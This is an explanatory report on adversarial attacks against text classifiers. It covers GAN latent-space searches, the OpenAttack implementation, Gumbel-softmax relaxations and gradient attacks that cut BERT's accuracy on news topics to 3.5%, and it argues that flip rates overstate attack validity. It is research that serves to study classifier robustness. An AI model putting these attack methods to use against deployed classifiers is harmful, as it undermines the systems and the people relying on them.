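# Why GAN-based adversarial attacks on text often produce disfluent sentences with a changed label

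## What is a text adversarial attack, and when is its output valid?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam, or positive or negative for a review. An adversarial attack searches for texts that the classifier under attack, called the victim classifier, labels wrongly but a human reader would easily label correctly. Researchers use these attacks to find where a classifier's labels differ from a human reader's, and sometimes to produce extra training data to correct these errors. Most attacks edit an existing text, usually by swapping a few words. Others train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks with opposed goals, to write the text. GAN-based attacks can change the victim's label at a high rate, but many of their sentences read badly or differ so much from the original that the new label is correct.

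An adversarial example is an input constructed so that the model under attack, called the victim, gets it wrong. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from film reviews. The victim labelled a review containing the words "terrible acting, terrible plot" negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific", and also replaced a few neutral words, and the victim switched to positive with 59.8% confidence. The new version is still clearly negative to a reader, so the victim has made a real error.

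The usual score for an attack is its flip rate, the share of attempts that change the victim's prediction. Most papers call it the attack success rate. Alzantot and colleagues report 97% on film reviews, starting from 1,000 reviews that the victim had classified correctly. The starting predictions need to be correct because flipping a wrong one may correct it.

A flip alone does not prove an error, though. Suppose the victim labels "the movie is great" positive. An attack changes the sentence to "the movie is awful", and the victim now labels it negative. This raises the flip rate but exposes no weakness, because the new review is negative and the victim was right both times. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) observe in *Elephant in the Room* that generating adversarial text would be trivial if such swaps counted, since a model could learn to replace every "amazing" with "awful".

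A little notation makes the gap exact. Write $f(x)$ for the label that the victim gives to a text $x$, and $o(x)$ for the label that a human reader would give. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, look for a text $x^*$ close to the original $x$ with

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x),$$

which says that the prediction changed. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, who work on images, require instead that

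$$o(x^*) \neq f(x^*),$$

which says that the prediction is wrong. The change from "great" to "awful" satisfies the first condition and fails the second. If the victim was right about the original, the two conditions agree exactly when $o(x^*) = o(x)$ in a two-class task, that is, when the edit leaves the true label alone. An attack that measures only the first condition is relying on closeness to the original to secure the label.

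### Why images get the label almost for free

Research on adversarial examples began with images, where a small change usually leaves the correct label the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration. Changing every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, made GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, label it a gibbon with high confidence.

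Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Take a simple classifier that multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and sums the results, and let $m$ be the average size of a weight. Shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 input values, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ the total moves by 210 times $m$, even though no value moves by more than 0.007. A person looking at the picture notices no change and still sees a panda, so nobody needs to check whether the correct label has changed.

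Words are discrete, with nothing halfway between them, so a text attack can't make the imperceptibly small changes that are possible in images. Alzantot and colleagues point out that a reader can see every substitution. A small edit can also change the meaning, as when adding the single word "not" turns praise into complaint. Xu and colleagues therefore treat preserving the label as a separate criterion for text, although visual similarity already implies it for images, and they argue that only people can judge whether a text meets it.

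### Three requirements on the output

Besides fooling the victim model, a rewritten sentence must meet three requirements. It must be fluent, meaning that it reads as normal language. It must keep the meaning of the original. It must also keep the label, so that a human reader would still put it in the original's class. A sentence can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other two.

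| Original | Rewrite | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The movie is great. | The movie great it is is. | Fluency |
| The movie is great. | The actors are great. | Meaning |
| Why did he leave? | Wherefore did he leave? | Label, if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English |
| The movie is great. | The movie is awful. | Meaning and label |

The "wherefore" case adapts an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris et al., 2020). It has to come from an unusual task, because in most tasks the label depends on the meaning. A positive film review is still positive if it is reworded but makes the same claims. This is why so many attacks try to preserve the label by measuring similarity in meaning. But the label can also stay the same when the meaning changes, as in the sentence about the actors, which is fluent and positive but about something else.

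Actual outputs tend to be messier than the table. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms, had changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". It changed another review, "A grating, emaciated flick", to "A grates, lanky flick". Both rewrites flipped the victim model's prediction.

In this report, a valid adversarial example is a text that the victim model gets wrong, that reads as normal language and whose true label is the intended one. A rewrite must also keep the original's meaning. Terminology varies between papers. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, use "validity" for the label alone and "naturalness" for whether people believe that a human wrote the text. They require both because an attacker gains nothing from a hateful message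 that no reader perceives as hateful, or from a phishing email whose strange grammar makes readers suspicious. Their participants put 28.14% of the adversarial reviews in a different class from the original, against about 11% for unaltered reviews. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) also had volunteers judge meaning, sentiment and fluency in separate tasks.

Natural language inference, also known as textual entailment, provides terms for describing how the meanings of two sentences relate. In this task, a model reads a first sentence (the premise) and a second (the hypothesis) and chooses one of three labels. If the premise is "the movie is great", then "the movie is good" follows from it (entailment), "the movie is awful" cannot also be true (contradiction), and "the movie is long" may be true or false (neutral). Some attacks target classifiers trained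 for this task, and others use one to filter their own outputs.

### Texts with no original

Some attacks generate text without a source sentence. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, train a model to write film reviews. The attacker picks a class, say negative, and the model writes a review that people should find negative but the victim should label positive. Because there is no original meaning to preserve, the review only has to be fluent and read as the chosen class. A "flip" here means that the victim's label differs from the class the attacker chose.

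The great/awful problem takes a different form with a generator. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, a 2019 paper on images, points out that a generator could ignore its intended class and produce pictures of the class the attacker wants the victim to report. A program that compares the victim's answer with the intended class would count every such picture as a success. The paper therefore counts an example only if human judges assign it the intended class.

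Song and colleagues measured how far the flip rate can exceed the share of valid examples. They generated 1,000 images for each handwritten digit, all of which the victim labelled as some other digit, so the flip rate was 100% by construction. Five crowd workers then judged what each image showed, and the majority vote decided the answer. Against the stronger of two victims, people saw the intended digit in 88.8% of the images overall, but in only 57.3% of those meant to be a "1", so more than two in five of the flips for that digit were not valid examples.

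### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a game between two networks. The generator $G$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$, the latent code, and turns it into a sample, such as a picture or a sentence. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample came from the real data and not from the generator. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The two networks train on one shared quantity, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

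$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first average is over real samples and is high when the discriminator scores them near 1, while the second is over generated samples and is high when it scores them near 0. A discriminator that scores every real sample 0.9 and every generated one 0.1 gets $2\log 0.9$, about −0.21. One that cannot distinguish the two and scores every sample 0.5 gets $2\log 0.5$, about −1.39.

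The generator affects only the second average, so it can lower the total only by producing samples that the discriminator scores as real. Training alternates between one or more discriminator steps and one generator step. Early on, when the discriminator scores all generated samples as fake with high confidence, the second term is almost flat and the generator learns little from it. At that stage, Goodfellow and colleagues train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same goal and a stronger signal.

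If both networks could represent any function, the game would have a single solution, in which generated samples follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator assigns every sample a probability of one half. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that the standard conditions for reaching a global solution fail when both players are neural networks, so actual networks are not guaranteed to reach it. Many later systems, including the one Zhao and colleagues use to attack text, are Wasserstein GANs, which make training more stable by replacing the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score from a network called a critic. Like the discriminator, the critic is trained to separate real samples from generated ones.

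The basic discriminator $D$ receives one sample and nothing else. If a generator rewrites "the movie is great" as "the movie is awful", $D$ receives only the second sentence, without the source sentence or its positive label. "The movie is awful" is an ordinary sentence in a collection of reviews, so a good discriminator should score it as real. Even the ideal solution of the game ensures only that the outputs, taken together, look like the real data. It does not tie any particular output to its input. Of the three requirements, the basic game therefore encourages only fluency, and only as far as training succeeds.

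Ren and colleagues bring the label into training by using one discriminator for each class, so that texts meant to be positive have to resemble real positive reviews. When they manually checked texts generated from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, they found 75% valid with these discriminators and 15% without them. Because the comparison removes the discriminators entirely, it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from training one per class and how much from having a discriminator at all. A discriminator for positive reviews also still never receives the source sentence, so it would accept "the actors are great" as readily as "the movie is great".

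## How does a GAN-based attack turn one sentence into another?

A basic GAN produces a sentence from a set of random numbers, called a latent code, and takes no sentence as input. To alter a particular sentence, such as "the movie is great", an attacker first has to find a latent code from which the generator would produce that sentence or something close to it. Zhao and colleagues do this and then try nearby codes until one yields a sentence that the victim model labels differently. Their method needs only the victim's outputs, so it also works on systems whose inner workings are hidden. They tried it on Google Translate as well as on classifiers.

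The attack relies on nearby codes producing natural sentences with similar meanings. Whether they do depends on how the system builds its codes.

### A GAN that works on codes

Training a generator to output words directly is difficult, because words are discrete. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, had found a way around this, and the attack reuses their system. (The first authors of the two papers are different people named Zhao.)

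An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the sentence code below, and the decoder turns a sentence code back into a sentence. Training raises the probability that the decoder assigns to the exact original, which means minimising

$$-\log p(x \mid \mathrm{enc}(x)).$$

A plain autoencoder has little reason to keep its codes in any order. Many lists of numbers match no sentence at all, and decoding one of them gives nonsense. Zhao, Kim and colleagues add a GAN to give the codes a more regular arrangement. A generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, drawn from a normal distribution, into a sentence code. A Wasserstein critic $C$ scores sentence codes, and its training raises

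$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[C(\mathrm{enc}(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[C(G(z))],$$

the gap between its average score for the codes of real sentences and its average score for generated codes. Each round of training has three steps. The first adjusts the encoder and decoder to reproduce the training sentences, the second adjusts the critic to widen the gap, and the third adjusts the encoder and the generator to close it. The encoder therefore has two jobs, since its codes must both preserve the sentence and resemble what the generator can produce.

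The critic compares codes, which are lists of numbers, rather than sentences. Training therefore encourages realistic codes, and fluency depends on whether the decoder turns a realistic code into a fluent sentence. Zhao, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that matching the codes does not obviously match the sentences. They prove that, in an idealised version, the training loss limits how far the generated sentences can differ as a group from real ones, but they add that actual training involves many approximations. The decoder also approximates, picking the most probable word at each step because finding the most probable whole sentence would take too long.

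Samples from the adversarial autoencoder read better than those from a plain autoencoder but worse than those from an ordinary language model. Researchers trained a separate language model on real sentences and measured its perplexity, or average surprise, on each set of samples. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent text. The plain autoencoder's samples scored 87.8, the adversarial one's 44.3 and the ordinary language model's 18.8. The adversarial system, trained on short, simple sentences, produced "Monks are running in court" and "The Two boys in glasses are all girl". *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, a 2018 comparison of sentence generators, includes the random sample "The Navy is winning to start the Globe" from the same kind of system trained on news-like text.

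### The inverter and the search

The generator turns a latent code into a sentence code. Zhao and colleagues add an inverter, a network that estimates which latent code would produce a given sentence code. They train it after the other networks. Its loss penalises any difference between a sentence code and the version reconstructed by passing it through the inverter and then the generator. It also penalises inverted codes that don't follow the normal distribution of the latent codes.

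In the text system, a latent code has 100 numbers and a sentence code has 300. The system trains on sentences of up to ten words from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs with inference labels.

Write $z' = I(\mathrm{enc}(x))$ for the latent code that the inverter $I$ assigns to the original sentence $x$. The adversarial example is then

$$x^* = \mathrm{dec}(G(z^*)), \quad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \lVert \tilde z - z' \rVert \ \text{ subject to } \ f(\mathrm{dec}(G(\tilde z))) \neq f(x).$$

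The attack looks for the latent code closest to $z'$ whose decoded sentence the victim labels differently from the original. The victim returns only labels, which don't indicate a direction to move in, so the attack has to search by trial and error.

The simpler of the two search methods, iterative stochastic search, searches outwards from $z'$ in thin shells. It draws 100 random codes at distances between 0 and 0.01 from $z'$, decodes each one and runs the victim on the resulting sentence. If no label changes, it moves to distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. Once a shell contains one or more codes that change the label, it returns the one closest to $z'$. Reaching a distance of 0.12 takes about 1,200 queries to the victim.

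The faster method, hybrid shrinking search, first draws codes from anywhere within a large radius of the original sentence's code. If any of them changes the victim's prediction, it keeps the closest and shrinks the radius to that distance. If none does, it draws again from the outer half of the range. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, it searches thin shells just inside the best distance found so far, and stops after a set number of shells with no change in prediction. Zhao and colleagues found this method about four times faster, with similar results. Both methods sample at random, so they may miss a closer code.

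The outward search stops only when the victim's label flips. It can keep widening until then, so a high flip rate would be weak evidence about the victim or the quality of the sentences.

### Changes before the search begins

Even if the search decoded $z'$ without changing it, the sentence might come out different, because it would still have passed through the encoder, the inverter, the generator and the decoder. The generator turns a list of 100 numbers into a sentence code of 300 numbers, and it can't produce every possible code. A code it can't produce comes back slightly altered.

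The autoencoder also loses information by itself. Zhao, Kim and colleagues measured its reconstruction loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the decoder assigns to the exact original. The loss was 1.06 for a plain autoencoder and 2.19 for the adversarial one. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, $p$ was typically about 35% and 11% respectively. The adversarial autoencoder was better at recovering the original from scrambled input, with a loss of 7.47 against 9.97 after four word swaps. But its repairs could add new content. Given "Pets down the galloping street", a scrambled version of "Pets galloping down the street", it produced "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine".

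Longer texts can drift much further. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) attack a news classifier with an encoder and decoder but no GAN. Before any perturbation, their system turned a story about American cyclists winning medals at the Athens Olympics into one about cricket between India and Australia. They accept such a reconstruction if the classifier gives it the same topic as the original, which here was sport. A reconstruction can therefore keep the label while losing the whole story, though two printed examples can't show how often this happens.

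The GAN attack doesn't count this drift as change, because it measures distance from $z'$, and a sentence that has already changed during inversion starts at distance zero. The attack succeeds when the victim's new answer differs from its answer for the original sentence, so a reconstruction that flipped the answer by itself would count as a success at almost no distance. Zhao and colleagues recognise that the inverter's accuracy matters for searching in the right neighbourhood, and they found that adjusting the latent code after inversion can improve the results.

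### Equal steps and unequal changes in meaning

The search uses distance in the latent space as a measure of how much a sentence has changed. But the codes are continuous and sentences are discrete, so a region of codes can decode to the same sentence. A step within that region leaves the sentence unchanged, while a step of the same length across its edge changes at least one word and sometimes many.

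Zhao, Kim and colleagues show this by moving between two latent codes in equal steps. One series starts with a man on a corner, moves to a lady at a racetrack, and then gives "A lot of people is outdoors in an urban setting" three times in a row. They also shifted codes in a chosen direction to change one feature of a sentence. In one example they count as successful, a shift meant to turn "boy" into "man" also turned a skateboard into a horse.

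The attack's own generator produces similarly uneven results. Zhao and colleagues perturbed "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" and got sentences in which the man plays an acoustic guitar, plays an accordion, or plays "with an elephant". They describe these perturbations as grammatical and close in meaning to the original, which is true of the acoustic guitar sentence but not the elephant one.

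Some evidence suggests that the codes are organised. For 250 sentences, Zhao, Kim and colleagues compared each sentence's code with the codes of others that differed from it by at most five word edits. The codes were much more alike in the adversarial system than in a plain autoencoder. But the number of word edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Swapping "great" for "awful" in a review is a single edit, so a latent space that keeps similar wording together would tend to place the two versions near each other, and the attack searches nearby codes first.

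Adversarial training does not guarantee that similar sequences stay close together in the latent space. In a toy experiment, *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) trained an adversarial autoencoder, closely related to the attack's text system, on sequences that fell into clear clusters. It mixed the clusters together in its latent space. Adding small random changes to the inputs during training largely restored the clusters, but the attack's text system has no such step.

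### A flip is the only test

The search doesn't check whether the new sentence keeps the original meaning, or whether the true label changed along with the classifier's prediction. This is a bigger problem on inference data, where the true label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis but the attack rewrites only the hypothesis. The autoencoder, generator and inverter never receive the premise, so they have no way to preserve the hypothesis's relation to it.

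One of the paper's examples pairs the premise "The man walks among the large trees" with the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods", and the correct label is neutral. Against one victim model, the attack changed the hypothesis to "The man is crying in the woods". The model predicted contradiction, which is wrong, since a man among trees may or may not be crying. Against a stronger victim model, the attack produced "The man is lost in a bed". That model also predicted contradiction, and many readers would agree, but the search counts both changes as successes.

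Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that a sample stays in the original's class if the perturbation is small enough, and they observe that large perturbations can produce samples that seem to belong to another class. They add that pixel attacks have the same limit, since too much noise can also change what an image shows. This comparison holds only for large perturbations, since small pixel changes are invisible.

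### Does the latent distance measure robustness?

Zhao and colleagues ran the hybrid search on 1,260 test sentences against three victim models. The weakest averages the word vectors and ignores word order. The LSTM, a recurrent network, processes the words in sequence, and the TreeLSTM also uses the sentence's grammatical structure. They then ran a pilot study on the two stronger models, with 20 sentence pairs and four responses to each question.

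| Victim | Test accuracy | Mean latent distance | Share of sentences where this victim needed the largest distance | Judged grammatical | Judged similar to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 62.0% | 0.12 | 0.15 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The attack needed larger distances to fool more accurate classifiers. Zhao and colleagues interpreted this distance as a measure of robustness that could rank classifiers even without labelled data. They also trained 80 classifiers of handwritten digits and found a strong correlation between accuracy and distance, but the text result comes from only three classifiers.

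The pilot study suggests a less favourable reading, that stronger victim models change their predictions only when the sentence's meaning has changed. People judged 81% of the rewrites against the LSTM similar to the original, but only 58% of those against the TreeLSTM. Both sets came from the same 20 pairs, generator and inverter, so inversion error alone can't explain the gap. It must come largely from how far the search had to go.

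Suppose the victim always agrees with a human reader, so that $f(x) = o(x)$ for every sentence. A search that went far enough would still find flips, but each would be a sentence whose true label had changed. The latent distance would be large, and no examples would be valid. Real victims don't always agree with human readers, but the more often they do, the more of their flips should be correct answers. A large latent distance can therefore be a sign of both a robust victim and an invalid rewrite.

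The distances also look misleadingly small. A typical latent code, a vector of 100 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, has a Euclidean length of about 10, so a move of 0.26 is less than 3% of that length. Yet people judged the rewrites produced by moves of that size dissimilar to the original sentences 42% of the time.

The pilot study is small. If every response covered all 20 pairs, each figure comes from 80 judgements. The difference in grammar, 0.86 against 0.78, could easily be chance with so few judgements, but the difference in similarity is less likely to be. Participants weren't asked for the true label, so the study can't show how many flips were real errors.

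A second small study gave results similar to those in the attack's own paper. In *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) took 20 rewrites made by this attack against the TreeLSTM, and their participants judged 79.6% semantically sound and 56.3% similar to the original. Dia and colleagues had a reason to find fault because they were promoting a rival method, but their method did only slightly better, at 83.7% and 60.4%. They did, however, use a stricter definition of success on text, which counts a rewrite only if a manual check finds that it keeps the original's label.

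### The public implementation

Researchers can test this attack with a ready-made version in *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2021). The toolkit has 15 attack models, and its code includes a GAN attacker based on the paper by Zhao, Dua and Singh. This implementation differs from the paper in ways that affect the quality of the output.

The attacker in OpenAttack has two modes, each named after the data its networks were trained on. The mode for inference data cuts every input to ten tokens, including a start marker, before the attack starts, so at most nine words of the original remain. Many film reviews and news stories would lose most of their content.

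This mode also searches much more coarsely than the paper's method does. It tries ten latent codes per round for up to six rounds, or 60 candidates at most. In the first round it shifts each number in the latent code by a random amount of up to 0.05, and it doubles this limit after every failed round. With 100 numbers per code, as in the paper, the first round's shifts typically have a total length of about 0.29, already more than the average distance of 0.26 that the paper reports for its strongest victim model. By the sixth round the typical length is about 9, nearly as long as a latent code, and the starting point hardly matters. This mode returns the closest candidate that meets the attack goal, without checking its grammar, meaning or true label.

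The default mode, for sentiment data, accepts up to 100 tokens but doesn't search the latent space. It passes the sentence through the autoencoder once with random noise switched on, takes the most probable word at each position and tests the result on the victim model. It also deletes words outside the vocabulary and cuts the output at the first full stop. This mode doesn't use the generator, the inverter or the critic, so any change of label comes from a faulty reconstruction. A comment at this point in the code reads "Something maybe wrong here". Poor sentences from the default mode are therefore weak evidence against the published method.

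### Generators trained against the victim

A second family of attacks uses the victim during training. The generator's objective rewards text that resembles real data and also includes a victim loss, a term that rewards wrong answers from the victim. The film-review generator of Ren and colleagues is trained this way. In the method of Zhao, Dua and Singh, by contrast, the generator is fully trained before the attack begins, so the victim affects only which of its sentences the search selects. A generator trained with a victim loss can produce a candidate in one pass, without a new search for every sentence. Dia and colleagues use a related objective without a GAN. Their loss combines the distance between the original and the rewrite with a victim term that applies only once the two are close enough. Training this way requires full access to the victim, including its weights. The victim loss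 changes what the generator learns to write, but it doesn't prevent the generator from changing the true label.

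## Why do word choices block the discriminator's training signal?

A generator learns by gradient descent. After each batch of samples, the training program calculates how the discriminator's score would change if each of the generator's weights were slightly larger, then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that improves the score. This calculation, called backpropagation, works backwards through the steps that produced the sample and multiplies their derivatives together. Every step in generating an image has a usable derivative, but the last step in generating a sentence is choosing a word, which has a derivative of zero and so makes the whole product zero. A victim loss has the same problem, because the victim classifier also takes words as input.

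### Why the derivative is zero

Say a generator has produced "the movie is" and scores three candidates for the next word: 2.0 for "great", 1.5 for "fine" and 0.2 for "awful". It picks the word with the highest score, an operation called argmax, and writes "great". If small changes to the weights raise the score of "fine" to 1.6, 1.7 or even 1.9, the output is still "great". It switches to "fine" only once that score passes 2.0.

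Write $s$ for a word's score, $x$ for the chosen word and $D$ for the discriminator's output. Backpropagation needs

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial s} = \frac{\partial D}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial s}.$$

The second factor is zero except at an exact tie, where it is undefined. The generator's weights therefore receive no training signal towards choosing "fine", however highly the discriminator scores it.

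Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *SeqGAN* that the discriminator's gradient specifies a slight change to the output, but the vocabulary probably has no word that corresponds to that change. Drawing a word at random according to its probability doesn't help, because the draw still returns a whole word, and a tiny change in the probabilities usually doesn't change which one.

### Replacing the word with a mixture

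One way round the problem is to skip the choice during training and pass on a weighted mixture of all the words. The softmax function turns scores into weights that add up to one:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread. For the three words above it gives these values:

| Temperature | great | fine | awful | Change in the weight of "great" per unit change in its own score |
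|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000 | 0.0009 |

At temperature 1, the weights change smoothly with the scores, so the gradient can pass. But the output is a mixture of 56% "great", 34% "fine" and 9% "awful" instead of a single word. Language networks represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, so the next network would receive a weighted average of three embeddings.

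At temperature 0.1, the output is almost exactly "great", and the derivative has fallen to 0.07. At 0.05, the derivative is almost zero. But if "great" and "fine" both had a score of 2.0, the derivative would be 2.5 at temperature 0.1 and 5 at 0.05. So at low temperatures, the generator gets almost no signal from most words and a very large one from words whose scores are nearly tied.

Softmax on its own returns the same mixture every time, whereas a generator should vary its output, writing "great" 56% of the time and "fine" 34%. The Gumbel-max trick produces this variety. It adds a random number to each score and takes the highest total. If each random number is $g = -\log(-\log u)$, where $u$ is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, each word wins with exactly its softmax probability $\pi_i$. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, kept the noise and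 replaced the final argmax with a softmax:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)}.$$

Suppose the noise is 0.1 for "great", 1.0 for "fine" and −0.3 for "awful". The totals become 2.1, 2.5 and −0.1, so this time "fine" has the highest total. Raw scores give the same mixture as $\log \pi_i$ because the two differ only by a constant. The formula gives weights of 0.38, 0.57 and 0.04 at temperature 1, and 0.02, 0.98 and 0.00 at temperature 0.1. The randomness is now an added number, and the derivative passes through the addition unchanged. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) proposed the same formula for training GANs on sequences.

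The resulting gradient is biased because it is correct for a generator that outputs mixtures of words, while the finished generator has to output single words. Lowering the temperature reduces this mismatch but makes the gradient more erratic, because the noise produces a near-tie on some draws and a clear winner on others. Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature and lower it, but never to zero. In one of their experiments the minimum was 0.5, at which "great" would have a weight of only 0.72 before any noise is added.

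They also describe a straight-through version. The forward pass makes a real choice, so the next network receives a single word, while the backward pass uses the derivative of the mixture, as if no choice had been made. This gradient is also biased, because the network didn't pass that mixture forward.

### Generated text that gives itself away

Without the straight-through step, the discriminator receives real and generated text in different formats. Each word in a real sentence is a one-hot vector, a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Each generated word is a softmax vector, which spreads its weight across many words. *TextKD-GAN* (Haidar and Rezagholizadeh, 2019) illustrates this with a vocabulary of two words. The real words are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the generator's outputs lie on the line segment between them. The discriminator can tell real text from generated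 text just by checking whether a point is at either end of the segment.

A rule such as "call the text generated if any word has a top weight below 0.99" could detect generated text without using anything about English. It would flag even a fluent sentence if the generator gave a little weight to alternative words. A generator trained against this rule can improve its score by making its mixtures sharper, regardless of which words get the most weight. Sharper mixtures usually have smaller derivatives, so this would also weaken the generator's training signal.

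The generator can sometimes learn even when the discriminator's job is easy. *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) agrees that telling the two formats apart is trivial, but notes that a Wasserstein loss still gives the generator a somewhat useful signal. The critic's score is unbounded, so it can keep sloping where an ordinary discriminator's output is almost flat, though the slope can reflect sharpness as well as language.

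A generator that writes one word at a time can also use its own mixture of words as input when it produces the next one. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) tests a recurrent generator that feeds its entire softmax output into the next step, to keep the chain of derivatives intact. In the three-word example, the generator would have to continue from a word that is partly "great", partly "fine" and slightly "awful".

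Haidar and Rezagholizadeh's remedy is to soften the real text too. They pass each real sentence through an autoencoder and give the discriminator the decoder's softmax output instead of one-hot vectors. They compared this with the usual one-hot method on sentences from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, generating 32 characters at a time. BLEU-4, which scores how many short sequences in the output also occur in real text, rose from 0.30 to 0.38, but on more varied news text it rose only from 0.11 to 0.13. The samples contained fewer invented words such as "walting", though one still read "A black man is going to down the".

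The softness of generated text therefore explains only some of the poor writing. The evidence is also limited, because BLEU-4 doesn't test whether a sentence makes sense. *Latent Code and Text-based Generative Adversarial Networks for Soft-text Generation* (Haidar, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues, 2019) applies the same remedy to whole words, with a vocabulary of 10,000. Each real word is one corner of a 10,000-dimensional space, and nearly every mixture of words falls between the corners.

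### Mixtures that fool the victim when the sentence doesn't

Another problem with optimising mixtures of words is that the victim model may label a mixture differently from a sentence drawn from it. For example, a toy victim might give "great" 2 points, "fine" 0.5 and "awful" −3, and label a review negative if the total is below zero. The attack's goal is to get a positive review labelled negative. A mixture of 50% "great", 10% "fine" and 40% "awful" totals −0.15, so the attack succeeds on the mixture. But the most probable word is "great", and a review with that word is labelled positive. If the attack samples a word instead, it draws "awful" 40% of the time. That flips the prediction, but the review is now negative, so the new label is correct.

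The gap exists in attacks without a GAN as well. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, use Gumbel-softmax but train no generator. For each text they optimise a table of scores $\Theta$, with a row for every position and a column for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The original tokens start with a score of 12 or 15 and all others with zero. In a vocabulary of 30,000, a score of 12 gives the original token a starting probability of about 84%. The attack then runs 100 rounds of gradient descent on

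$$L(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde\pi)\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\big(1 - R(x, \tilde\pi)\big),$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the sequence of mixtures drawn from $\Theta$. The first term is the victim loss, which falls to zero once the victim prefers a wrong label by a set margin. The second is a fluency term, the average surprise of a fixed language model. In the third, $R$ is BERTScore, a similarity measure that compares the words of two texts in context. This term includes the original sentence $x$, which the discriminator in a basic GAN never receives. The language model also stays fixed, so it can't learn to pick out mixtures as a discriminator can.

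Some sampled sentences may not fool the victim even when the loss on the mixtures is low, so Guo and colleagues draw up to 100 sentences from the finished table and stop at the first one the victim gets wrong. This reduced the accuracy of the widely used language model BERT on news topics from 95.1% to 3.5%. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) uses the same approach on translation systems, optimising mixtures and then sampling until a real sentence damages the translation enough.

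Sampled tokens can also change when they are converted to text and split into tokens again. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the attack sampled the pieces "jui" and "cy", which form "juicy", but the victim model's tokenizer split the word into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed this way, which had little effect on the results.

The fluency term helps. Guo and colleagues attacked a news story about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union, once with the term and once without. Without it, the text mentioned a "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With it, the words were real, but the story described a "eurozone Union" and talks with Barcelona. Both versions changed the victim model's label from world news to business.

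The similarity term was less reliable on short words that matter a lot to the meaning. One sentence in Guo and colleagues' inference data began "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration", and the attack changed "no" to "varying". The victim model's answer went from contradiction to entailment, which counts as a success, although the change removed the negation that made the original a contradiction. Guo and colleagues present this example as preserving most of the meaning. Their human test doesn't settle whether such changes preserve meaning, because it only asked people to pick the altered text out of a pair within ten seconds. People chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

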